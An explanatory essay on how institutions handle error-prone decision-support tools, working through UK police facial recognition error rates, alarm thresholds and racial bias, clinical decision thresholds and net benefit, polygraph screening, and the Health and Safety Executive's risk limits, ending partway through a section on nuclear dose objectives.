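# How safety-critical institutions use imperfect decision-support tools: error rates, thresholds and accountability

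## What counts as an error, and how errors are counted

A decision-support tool is a device or program whose output informs a decision that a person or institution formally makes. Hospitals, airlines, police forces, regulators and armies have depended on such tools, including laboratory blood tests and radar screens, since long before any of them contained artificial intelligence. The tool raises an alarm or produces a score, and a nurse, pilot or constable decides whether to act on it.

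A sepsis alert is a program that tracks a hospital patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and warns staff when the pattern suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A collision warning in a cockpit projects the paths of two aircraft a short time ahead and sounds if those paths come too close. A face-matching camera on a street compares passers-by with photographs of people the police are looking for.

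All three will sometimes be wrong, however well their makers build them, because the evidence still fits more than one explanation when an alarm would be useful. A patient fresh from surgery can have a fever and a fast pulse without sepsis, while a patient in the first hours of sepsis can look fairly well. The collision warning has to sound while there is still time to turn, before anyone knows whether the other pilot was about to turn anyway. Two strangers can look alike on camera, and a man with a new beard can look unlike his custody photograph.

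### Four outcomes

For each patient, aircraft or face, the tool either raises an alarm or doesn't, and its target is either present or absent. A true positive is an alarm when the target is present. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm when the target is absent. A false negative, or miss, is no alarm when the target is present. A true negative is no alarm when the target is absent.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common real cases are among everything the tool examines. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct, and it depends on all of the other three:

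positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The formula has an awkward consequence when real cases are rare. Suppose a camera recognises 89% of the people on its list and wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 of everyone else. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured these rates at Britain's National Physical Laboratory for the software London's police use, at its default setting and with 10,000 photographs to match against. Suppose also that a million people walk past the camera in three different places.

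| Listed people among passers-by | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 890 | 167 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 167 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 167 | 5% |

The camera is equally accurate in every row. Only the share of listed people among passers-by changes, and this lowers the chance that an alarm is right from more than four in five to one in twenty. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US body of forensic experts, also warns that where few listed people are present, even a high-performing system may produce more false alerts than correct ones.

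### Ten false alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has published enough about its cameras for us to do these sums on a real case. Officers film a stretch of pavement, for instance with cameras on the roof of a van. Software turns each face into a mathematical template, compares it with a watchlist of photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score. A score above the alarm threshold produces an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

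Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false, according to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025). Officers left four of the ten misidentified people alone, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

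| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 2,067 true positives | Unknown number of misses |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 false positives | About 3.1 million true negatives |

The Met publishes an error rate of 0.0003%, which is the ten errors divided by the number of faces. Dividing the same ten by the number of alerts gives 0.48%, roughly 1,500 times larger. Both rates are correct. The first matters to a passer-by who is on no watchlist, whose chance of being flagged by mistake is about 1 in 310,000. The second matters to an officer who has just received an alert, because the chance that it has flagged the wrong person is about 1 in 208.

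British police count errors per face scanned because they follow College of Policing guidance. The College's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines the false alert rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone who passes through the camera's zone, and states that it should be 0.1% or less in most situations. The Met's rate is about 300 times lower. But at 0.1%, the same 3.1 million faces would have produced 3,100 false alerts alongside the 2,067 correct ones, so a force could meet the College's standard while most of its alerts were wrong.

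The campaign group Big Brother Watch has pressed this objection for years. Its best example is a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The error rate was 0.081% by the police method, which is within the College's later limit, and 87.5% by the group's method. Over all the Met's deployments from 2016 to May 2023, the group counted 150 false matches out of 175. The dispute goes back at least to 2019, when University of Essex researchers commissioned by the Met studied its early trials. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reported that they found 81% of flagged suspects were false matches, while the Met's own method gave about 1 in 1,000. The Essex study also found that 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop, or 64%, were wrong. The same trials therefore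 had three error rates, depending on whether errors were divided by faces, flags or stops.

The police have a serious reply, also made in OSAC's guidance, that looking only at the alerts ignores the enormous number of times the system correctly raised none. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met and nationally, says in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* that people who trigger no alert go "peacefully on their way". The share of alerts that are wrong also varies with the number of people on the watchlist who happen to be in the street, so it is a poor measure for comparing two pieces of software. The per-face rate is much steadier, provided the watchlist and the threshold stay the same.

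The campaigners' arithmetic is now much less damaging to the Met, since more than 99% of its recent alerts were right, but it is as damaging as ever to British Transport Police, which polices the railways. By June 2026, that force's trial at busy London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is an error rate of 0.0003% per face, the same as the Met's, but 100% per alert. By September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with a single false match and no arrests directly from the cameras, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The extra scans alone had lowered the per-face error rate to 0.0002%.

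Even counting errors involves some judgement, because nobody knows for certain who a passer-by is until an officer checks, and officers don't check everyone. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of individual deployments, sorts alerts into four columns by whether they were true or false and confirmed or unconfirmed. On 8 January 2026 in King Street, Hammersmith, the cameras scanned roughly 21,000 faces and raised eight alerts. The log lists seven as confirmed true and one as true but unconfirmed. Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen people trigger an alert, walk on without being stopped, and sometimes be recorded as correct matches. OSAC's guidance describes the opposite mistake, in which an operator dismisses a correct alert. Only ten false alerts were recorded in the year, so if another twenty had been wrongly recorded as true, the actual rate would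 be three times as high.

A correct alert means only that the person was on the watchlist. Some people are on it because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers may stop such a person, find everything in order and move on. There were 2,067 correct alerts and 962 arrests, and Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. That complaint is about who belongs on the list, so it doesn't make those alerts false positives.

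### The people the cameras missed

The Met's table has no figure for misses, and using the system on the street cannot supply one. When a man on the watchlist walks past and the software fails to match him, no picture appears on the operator's screen. The system deletes his template at once, as it does for everyone who does not match, so the Met cannot distinguish him from a true negative.

The two published percentages, 0.0003% and 0.48%, would be the same however many listed people the cameras missed. If the cameras caught 89% of the listed people who passed, about 2,320 passed and about 250 were missed. If they caught only half, they missed as many as they found.

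The rail trial has this problem. More than 470,000 people passed the Met's cameras in its Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The railway police scanned a comparable number and arrested nobody as a direct result. This is probably because the base rate was lower, with hardly anyone on the railway watchlist passing through those stations. But the record would be the same if people on the watchlist had passed through and the cameras had failed to recognise them.

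To measure how often facial recognition detects people on a watchlist, the police have to use people whose presence they can verify. The College of Policing tells forces to put known subjects, such as their own staff, on a "Blue Watchlist", send them past the cameras and count how often an alert follows. The College calls the result the true recognition rate, which is the same as sensitivity.

The largest British exercise of this kind took place in July and August 2022, during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reused the footage to test a different company's software, describes the procedure. The testers recruited 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets, photographed them, and had each walk through the zone about ten times among the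 ordinary crowd. Barcodes on the volunteers' badges logged a total of 3,988 passes. The testers later replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and some 180,000 custody pictures of other people, and counted any pass without a correct match as a miss. They then removed the volunteers from the list and replayed the video, so that any match for a volunteer's face was a false alarm.

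Mansfield's 89% for the Met's software and the 89% for Corsight's newer product both came from this footage. Both figures probably overstate how well the software would perform in police use. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, but someone avoiding arrest may keep their head down. In the Corsight test, the watchlist photographs were also taken on the same day as the walks, while the police may have only an old picture of the person they want to find.

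### Rates, margins and limits

The Corsight result shows why an error rate needs a margin of error. The measured sensitivity was 89.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which puts the true value for those conditions between about 87.5% and 91%. This range allows for chance variation in the sample, and more walks would narrow it.

The margin of error does not allow for differences between locations. On one July day in Oxford Street the software recognised 84% of passes; three weeks later at Piccadilly Circus it recognised 93%. Both figures lie outside the overall margin, and the gap is too large to put down to chance, though the mix of volunteers also differed between the days. With the Met's software, Mansfield found that recognition worsened in crowds, where taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. A force that moves its cameras from a van to a lamppost therefore can't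 assume that the error rate will stay the same. Tools need operating limits, the conditions of use for which they have been tested and approved. For face-matching cameras these would cover things like the light, the angle of the face, the size of the watchlist and the height of the camera, which OSAC's guidance puts at roughly 1.8 to 2.4 metres for best results.

Margins of uncertainty matter most when errors are few. If false alerts varied only by chance, a year with 10 of them would be compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 5 to 18. The 2025 annual report was still the latest on the Metropolitan Police's list of documents in August 2026, but the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a newer count of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year". A motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) dates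 that count to calendar 2025, so it shares nine months with the period the annual report covers. The increase from 10 to 12 doesn't show that performance declined.

A count of zero also has a margin of error. Mansfield's false alarm rate of 1 in 6,000 would have meant about 500 false alerts in the Met's year, fifty times what the force recorded. A stricter threshold could explain much of the gap. The test used 0.6, the 2026 log shows 0.64, and at 0.64 Mansfield saw no false alarms. The stricter threshold also causes more misses, but that is a separate matter. Zero false alarms in 3,988 passes is still compatible with a true rate of around 1 in 24,000 on a watchlist of 10,000, and the margin is wider than that suggests because the passes came from only 401 faces.

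The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of black people among those who walked past. If that share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If it was 40%, chance would do so about 1% of the time. Mansfield found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but at lower settings significantly more black volunteers were wrongly flagged. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a bias, though ten cases can't settle the question.

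All of these figures describe the cameras alone. Officers also look for wanted people without cameras, using briefing photographs, descriptions and memory, and they sometimes stop the wrong person or miss someone who is wanted. This present practice has its own error rate, even if nobody has measured it. One wrong alert in 208 could be a great improvement on that rate or no improvement at all. An error rate means little without the base rate, the denominator and the error rate of present practice.

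## Where to set the alarm: weighing misses against false alarms

Most decision-support tools, like the Met's cameras, raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold that the institution chooses. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real cases but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. A threshold could avoid both kinds of error only if every real case scored higher than every non-case, and in practice the scores nearly always overlap.

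### Moving along the curve

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the software that British police use for face searches of the Police National Database, a shared intelligence system with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. A detective can submit a still from a shop's security camera, and the software returns the stored photographs that score above the threshold. The testers used a smaller database of about 180,000 pictures. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in it and 3,914 for people who weren't.

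| Alarm threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

A search for someone in the database succeeded if it returned the right person. A search for someone not in the database was a false positive if it returned anyone. The false positive rate equals 1 minus specificity.

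Each row becomes a point on a graph with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from early radar research, where the problem was how faint a blip to treat as an aircraft. The curve runs from the corner where the tool flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A tool that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal, and a good one gives a curve that bows towards the top left. Changing the threshold only moves the tool along its curve, so improving the curve itself takes better software or better pictures.

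As the threshold falls, each extra detection brings more false positives. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 raises sensitivity by 5.5 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.2 points. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raises sensitivity by only 0.3 points and the false positive rate by 19.5. Somewhere in between, a further drop stops being worthwhile, but finding that point requires knowing the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does, as well as the curve.

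### The probability at which to act

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a probability p of being ill. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H the harm of treating someone who isn't, both compared with giving no treatment and both in the same unit. Treating the patient then brings an average gain of

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The gain is above zero when p × B is greater than H − p × H. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, so the doctor should treat when

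p > H ÷ (H + B)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this way of thinking into medicine, and *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) is their best-known account of it. A miss deprives an ill patient of the benefit of treatment, so the size of that benefit measures how bad the miss is. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should treat at any probability of illness above 1 in 21, or 4.8%, even though most patients treated near that threshold will be healthy.

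The same arithmetic gives very high thresholds where needless action does more harm than a miss. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 in 11, about 91%.

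The rule needs a probability, but many tools don't supply one. A face-matching score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms aren't comparable. To turn a score into a probability, someone has to check how often matches with that score are correct among the people the tool will examine.

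### Ten thousand patients

An institution that sets one threshold for all its patients can add up the gains and harms across them. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a tool with two possible settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
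| Healthy patients flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 41% |

The total number of errors is a poor basis for choosing a setting because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. By that measure, setting B, with 129 errors, is far better than setting A, with 505, but not using the tool at all is better still. That would raise no false alarms and be 99% accurate, but it would miss all 100 ill patients.

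Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a better measure in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). They called it net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients and pₜ is the probability above which treatment is worthwhile, H ÷ (H + B), so the last fraction equals H ÷ B. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, each false alarm therefore cancels a twentieth of a true positive. The result per 10,000 patients is 90 − 495/20 = 65.25 for setting A and 70 − 99/20 = 65.05 for setting B.

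| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Setting A | Setting B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.0 | 50.2 | −1,880 |
| 20 | 65.3 | 65.1 | −395 |
| 50 | 80.1 | 68.0 | −98 |

(The figures are net benefit per 10,000 patients; switching the tool off and treating nobody scores zero.)

If missing an ill patient is considered as bad as 20 false alarms, the two settings are nearly equal, because A finds 20 more ill patients than B but raises 396 more false alarms, or 19.8 for each extra patient found. If a miss is considered as bad as 50 false alarms, A is better. If it is considered as bad as only 5, B is much better, and A is worse than having no tool, even though it detects nine in ten ill patients.

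The best threshold depends on the base rate as well as on how bad each kind of error is. If 500 of the 10,000 patients were ill, A would find 100 more of them than B and raise 380 more false alarms, or 3.8 for each extra patient found. A hospital that thought a miss five times as bad as a false alarm should then prefer A. So an emergency department and a routine check-up clinic could agree on how bad each error is and still need different thresholds if their base rates differ.

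Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a test is worth doing. At a ratio of 20, and if the test does no harm, setting A is useful for patients whose chance of illness before the test is between about 0.3% and 32%. Below that range, even a patient who triggers the alarm is too unlikely to be ill to justify treatment. Above it, the doctor should treat the patient whether or not the alarm sounds.

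People can use these calculations without agreeing on an exact ratio. Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit as a curve over the range of ratios that reasonable people might hold. In the hospital example, two doctors who put the ratio at 30 and 100 can both choose A despite their disagreement. Doctors who put it at 10 and 40 would choose differently, and more data about the tool won't settle their disagreement.

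Net benefit does not measure how gains and harms are distributed, a limitation that matters a great deal outside medicine. It adds them into one total, which is the same whether the 495 false alarms fall evenly on all the healthy patients or mostly on one group of them.

### Ten spies

When real cases are rare enough, there may be no good setting. The US National Research Council gave an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the Department of Energy, which was giving lie-detector tests to staff with access to nuclear secrets. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed that the area under the polygraph's ROC curve was 0.90, which is generous for staff screening and means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten.

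With a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, the test would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, leaving investigators with about 200 innocent suspects for each spy caught. With a threshold high enough to fail only about 40 loyal employees, the test would classify more than 99.5% of the staff correctly but miss eight of the ten spies.

By the net benefit formula, the lower threshold beats having no test only if catching a spy is worth putting about 200 loyal people under suspicion. It beats the strict threshold only if catching each of the six extra spies is worth putting about 260 under suspicion. Somebody guarding nuclear weapons might accept those ratios, but they hold only if investigators can then pick out the eight spies from the 1,606 suspects, and there's no quick test for that. Under the strict threshold, eight spies pass, and if managers relax about everyone who passes,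 those spies are safer than they were before the test. The council warned against this overconfidence and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

An easy and reliable second check would change where the alarm should be set, because a false alarm would then lead only to that check. British police make this argument about their face searches.

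### A month at the higher threshold

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned tests of the Police National Database's face search in the winter of 2023. The software's maker, Cognitec, released the version tested in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

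Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy among British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month. The public learned of this only in December 2025, when *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reported it from the council's internal documents.

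Forces had complained that the search was producing too few leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, so a fall of that size would mean roughly 10,500 fewer searches returning a possible match. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had significantly reduced the bias, but recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

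The police had a reasonable case for a low threshold. A miss in a search like this can leave an attacker unidentified, while a false positive is at first only a wrong face on an operator's screen. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, that the results are intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers must find other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey also report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake. If the checks work, H is small and a low threshold makes sense. The police inspectorate has since found that some investigators acted on matches without checking enough.

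The police's case has a weakness because 56% and 14% are the shares of searches that returned *possible* matches. Some of those matches were wrong, and removing them is an improvement. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only 7 of every 99 correct matches, but in real use it cut the share of searches returning possible matches by three-quarters. The larger drop is probably due partly to false matches being removed and partly to real pictures being much worse than the laboratory's. The test photographs were mostly sharp, well-posed portraits, and a blurred still from a security camera may score poorly even against the right person. To find out how many correct matches the higher threshold removed, the police needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches.

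Outsiders couldn't do the calculation either, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office disclosed that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches 99% on this measure only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The police were therefore probably using a threshold in the range where the false positives and the differences between groups appear.

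Critics were unimpressed by the operational argument. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its racial and gender biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", and added that wrong matches also waste police time. The campaign group Liberty (2025) said it was "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

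### Who gets the false alarms

At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found a false positive rate of 0.04% in searches with a picture of a white person, 4.0% for an Asian person and 5.5% for a black person. The rate was 9.9% for black women, 0.4% for black men and 0.1% for white women. It also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41. Chance can't explain the gap between the rates for black and white people, but the ratio of 5.5 to 0.04 is imprecise because the rate for white people rests on so few errors that its margin of error is as large as the rate itself.

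These errors harm people in the database who resemble the person in the submitted picture, not that person. Those harmed mostly belong to the same group as the person pictured. A black woman whom the police once photographed in custody is more likely than a white man in the same position to turn up as a possible suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, and so removed the difference in false positives between groups, but it made misses less equal. Sensitivity fell from about 99% for all three groups at 0.80 to 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for black people at 0.90. With this software and these photographs, the police couldn't have both roughly equal misses and roughly equal false alarms at a single threshold.

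The laboratory's figures also show who gains and who pays when the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.80.

| Person in the submitted picture | Extra correct matches per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | Extra false positives per 1,000 searches for someone not in it |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 18 | 0 |
| White women | 18 | 1 |
| Black men | 36 | 4 |
| Asian women | 4 | 30 |
| Asian men | 0 | 49 |
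| Black women | 14 | 87 |

The extra correct matches come from a handful of searches in each group, so the smaller differences in that column mean little. The pattern in the last column is much clearer. For white men, the lower threshold added no false positives. For black women, it added about six for each extra correct match, assuming the police search equally often for people in the database and people outside it. For Asian men, it added 49 false positives per 1,000 searches and no correct matches. Averaged over everyone, the change adds about 25 false positives for 16 correct matches, which a police force could easily defend, but the average doesn't show that some groups get nearly all of the false positives.

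One option is to set a separate threshold for each group. With thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for white women, sensitivity is similar, at 98.0% and 98.6%, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from nearly ten percentage points to about one. But the software or its operator would first have to classify every face by race and sex, and would sometimes get it wrong. The police would also be openly applying different standards to different races, which is legally risky even when the aim is to treat people more equally.

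The choice of pictures also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted pictures had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. White men would then make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches, compared with 4% if the police searched for all groups equally often. The laboratory reasonably concluded that who the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. But the bias still does harm, since Black women make up about 1% of the arrests in that calculation and 9% of the false matches.

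Mansfield's tests of the Met's live cameras showed a similar pattern, with significant differences between ethnic groups only at the lower thresholds. If an institution checks its tool for bias at one setting and then uses it at a lower one, the check can miss bias that appears only at the lower setting.

### A better curve

A better tool can reduce both misses and false alarms at once. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, intended for a national face-matching service. In the laboratory's tests, it had a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for every group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If it did as well on real cases, choosing a threshold within that range would involve almost no trade-off between the two kinds of error.

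The newer software probably won't do quite so well in police searches. The testers used photographs similar to those in the Cognitec test, and the old software had also been nearly perfect at ranking those. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The police still had to choose between more misses and more false alarms, because real pictures are worse. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the Cognitec test, so it is likely to contain far more lookalikes. Still, a tool with a better trade-off between misses and false alarms should lose fewer correct matches when the police raise its threshold. That is a good reason to replace software from 2020 instead of arguing about where to set its threshold.

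In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational testing of the new algorithm to begin early in 2026. But in November 2026 the inspectorate reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The mix of searches may have changed since 2024, but 74% is far higher than the 14% that forces found unacceptable.

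### Who is entitled to choose

Every alarm threshold implies a judgment about how many innocent people it is worth putting under suspicion to identify one more attacker, even if the people who set it never considered the question or left the manufacturer's default in place. Engineers can measure the tradeoff between misses and false alarms, and statisticians can estimate the base rate, but neither can measure how many false alarms are worth accepting.

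Doctors can partly solve this problem by asking the patient. The patient gains from a correct alarm and suffers from a false one, so their view of the right balance between misses and false alarms deserves a lot of weight. When police search a photograph database, however, the victim of an assault gains from a low threshold, while the harm from false alarms falls on a stranger who may never learn of the search, and neither can consent for the other.

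The police, who wanted the leads, set the threshold for the Police National Database. There is a case for this, because detectives know better than anyone what a lead is worth, and the right ratio for a murder is surely different from the right ratio for shoplifting. But that expertise concerns B, the value of a lead, and gives the police no special authority over H, the harm to people wrongly suspected. A force that hears daily from victims and seldom from people who were wrongly matched is likely to underrate that harm.

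The choice also went without outside scrutiny at first, because Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias about 14 months after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

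The new algorithm may bring the same arrangement back. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia tests, says the recommended settings will be based on the evidence, but adds that the police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". The 2024 reversal came about in roughly that way. The government now plans a law and an independent oversight body for these technologies. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan, but said its missing details include who will decide whether each application works and is acceptable.

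The police should probably propose the threshold, since they have most of the relevant knowledge, but a body that doesn't depend on the leads should approve it. Both would need to know the expected misses and false alarms for each group. Publishing the threshold might help some offenders slightly, though the number 0.80 would probably be of little use to a man caught on a shop's camera. A force that wanted a lower threshold would also have to defend publicly six wrong faces for every extra right one when the picture shows a black woman.

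## How much risk institutions accept, and how they decide

An alarm threshold determines how a tool's errors divide into misses and false alarms, but not how much total harm a police force, hospital or airline may cause. For that, an institution needs a risk limit, the highest rate or probability of harm it will accept from an activity or system. Judges, engineers and doctors debated such limits long before AI, and most of their answers follow one of four rules. An institution can weigh the cost of each precaution against the risk it removes, require a new system to be no worse than the old one, set a numerical limit in advance, or let the permitted error rate vary with the stakes.

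### The cost of propping up a mine

In the 1940s an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed and killed a British miner named Edwards. The law required mine owners to make their roads secure so far as was "reasonably practicable", and the National Coal Board argued that propping up every road in every mine would cost too much. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that the relevant cost was that of securing that one road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could leave out a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

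Parliament used the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, takes it to mean that employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly isn't.

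Most cases lie in between, and HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross. Its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb from the 1980s. For risks to workers, they accept a refusal to take a precaution only if it would cost more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

Suppose a guard rail would halve a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers, and would last 20 years. On average, it would prevent a tenth of a death over that time. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the rail is worth £200,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would reject the rail at any higher price. If the benefit is multiplied by a factor of 3, the company must buy the rail unless it costs more than £600,000.

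Weighing costs alone would permit any risk if the precautions were expensive enough, so HSE added limits. These originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did this for nuclear power and then, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), for every industry.

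| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE does not usually press for more |

The lowest figure is far below the background risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE says the upper limits, which it derived from the activities that are hardest to control, "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction, so even dangerous industries were well inside the limit for workers. In practice, then, nearly all the pressure to improve safety comes from weighing costs.

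HSE also departs from its numerical limits when an average conceals uneven risk. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a much higher risk than everyone else, so HSE still enforced the rules firmly. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical death rate was low and such licences are normally for things like explosives. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that figure on the risk ministers had judged just tolerable for people living around the oil and chemical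 plants at Canvey Island.

### How a limit creeps downwards

The main complaint about ALARP is that nobody knows when to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, traces the problem through one number. The Office for Nuclear Regulation started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. It combined this with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, however small the dose:

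0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The objective for anyone living outside a nuclear site became 0.02 millisieverts a year, about a quarter of the dose from a single transatlantic flight. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. Officially, the objective only marks the dose below which inspectors should stop spending time on a case, but the Taskforce found that both companies and inspectors treat it as a target. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose objectives for all companies because those that did better than required had brought down the industry's average doses. It acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

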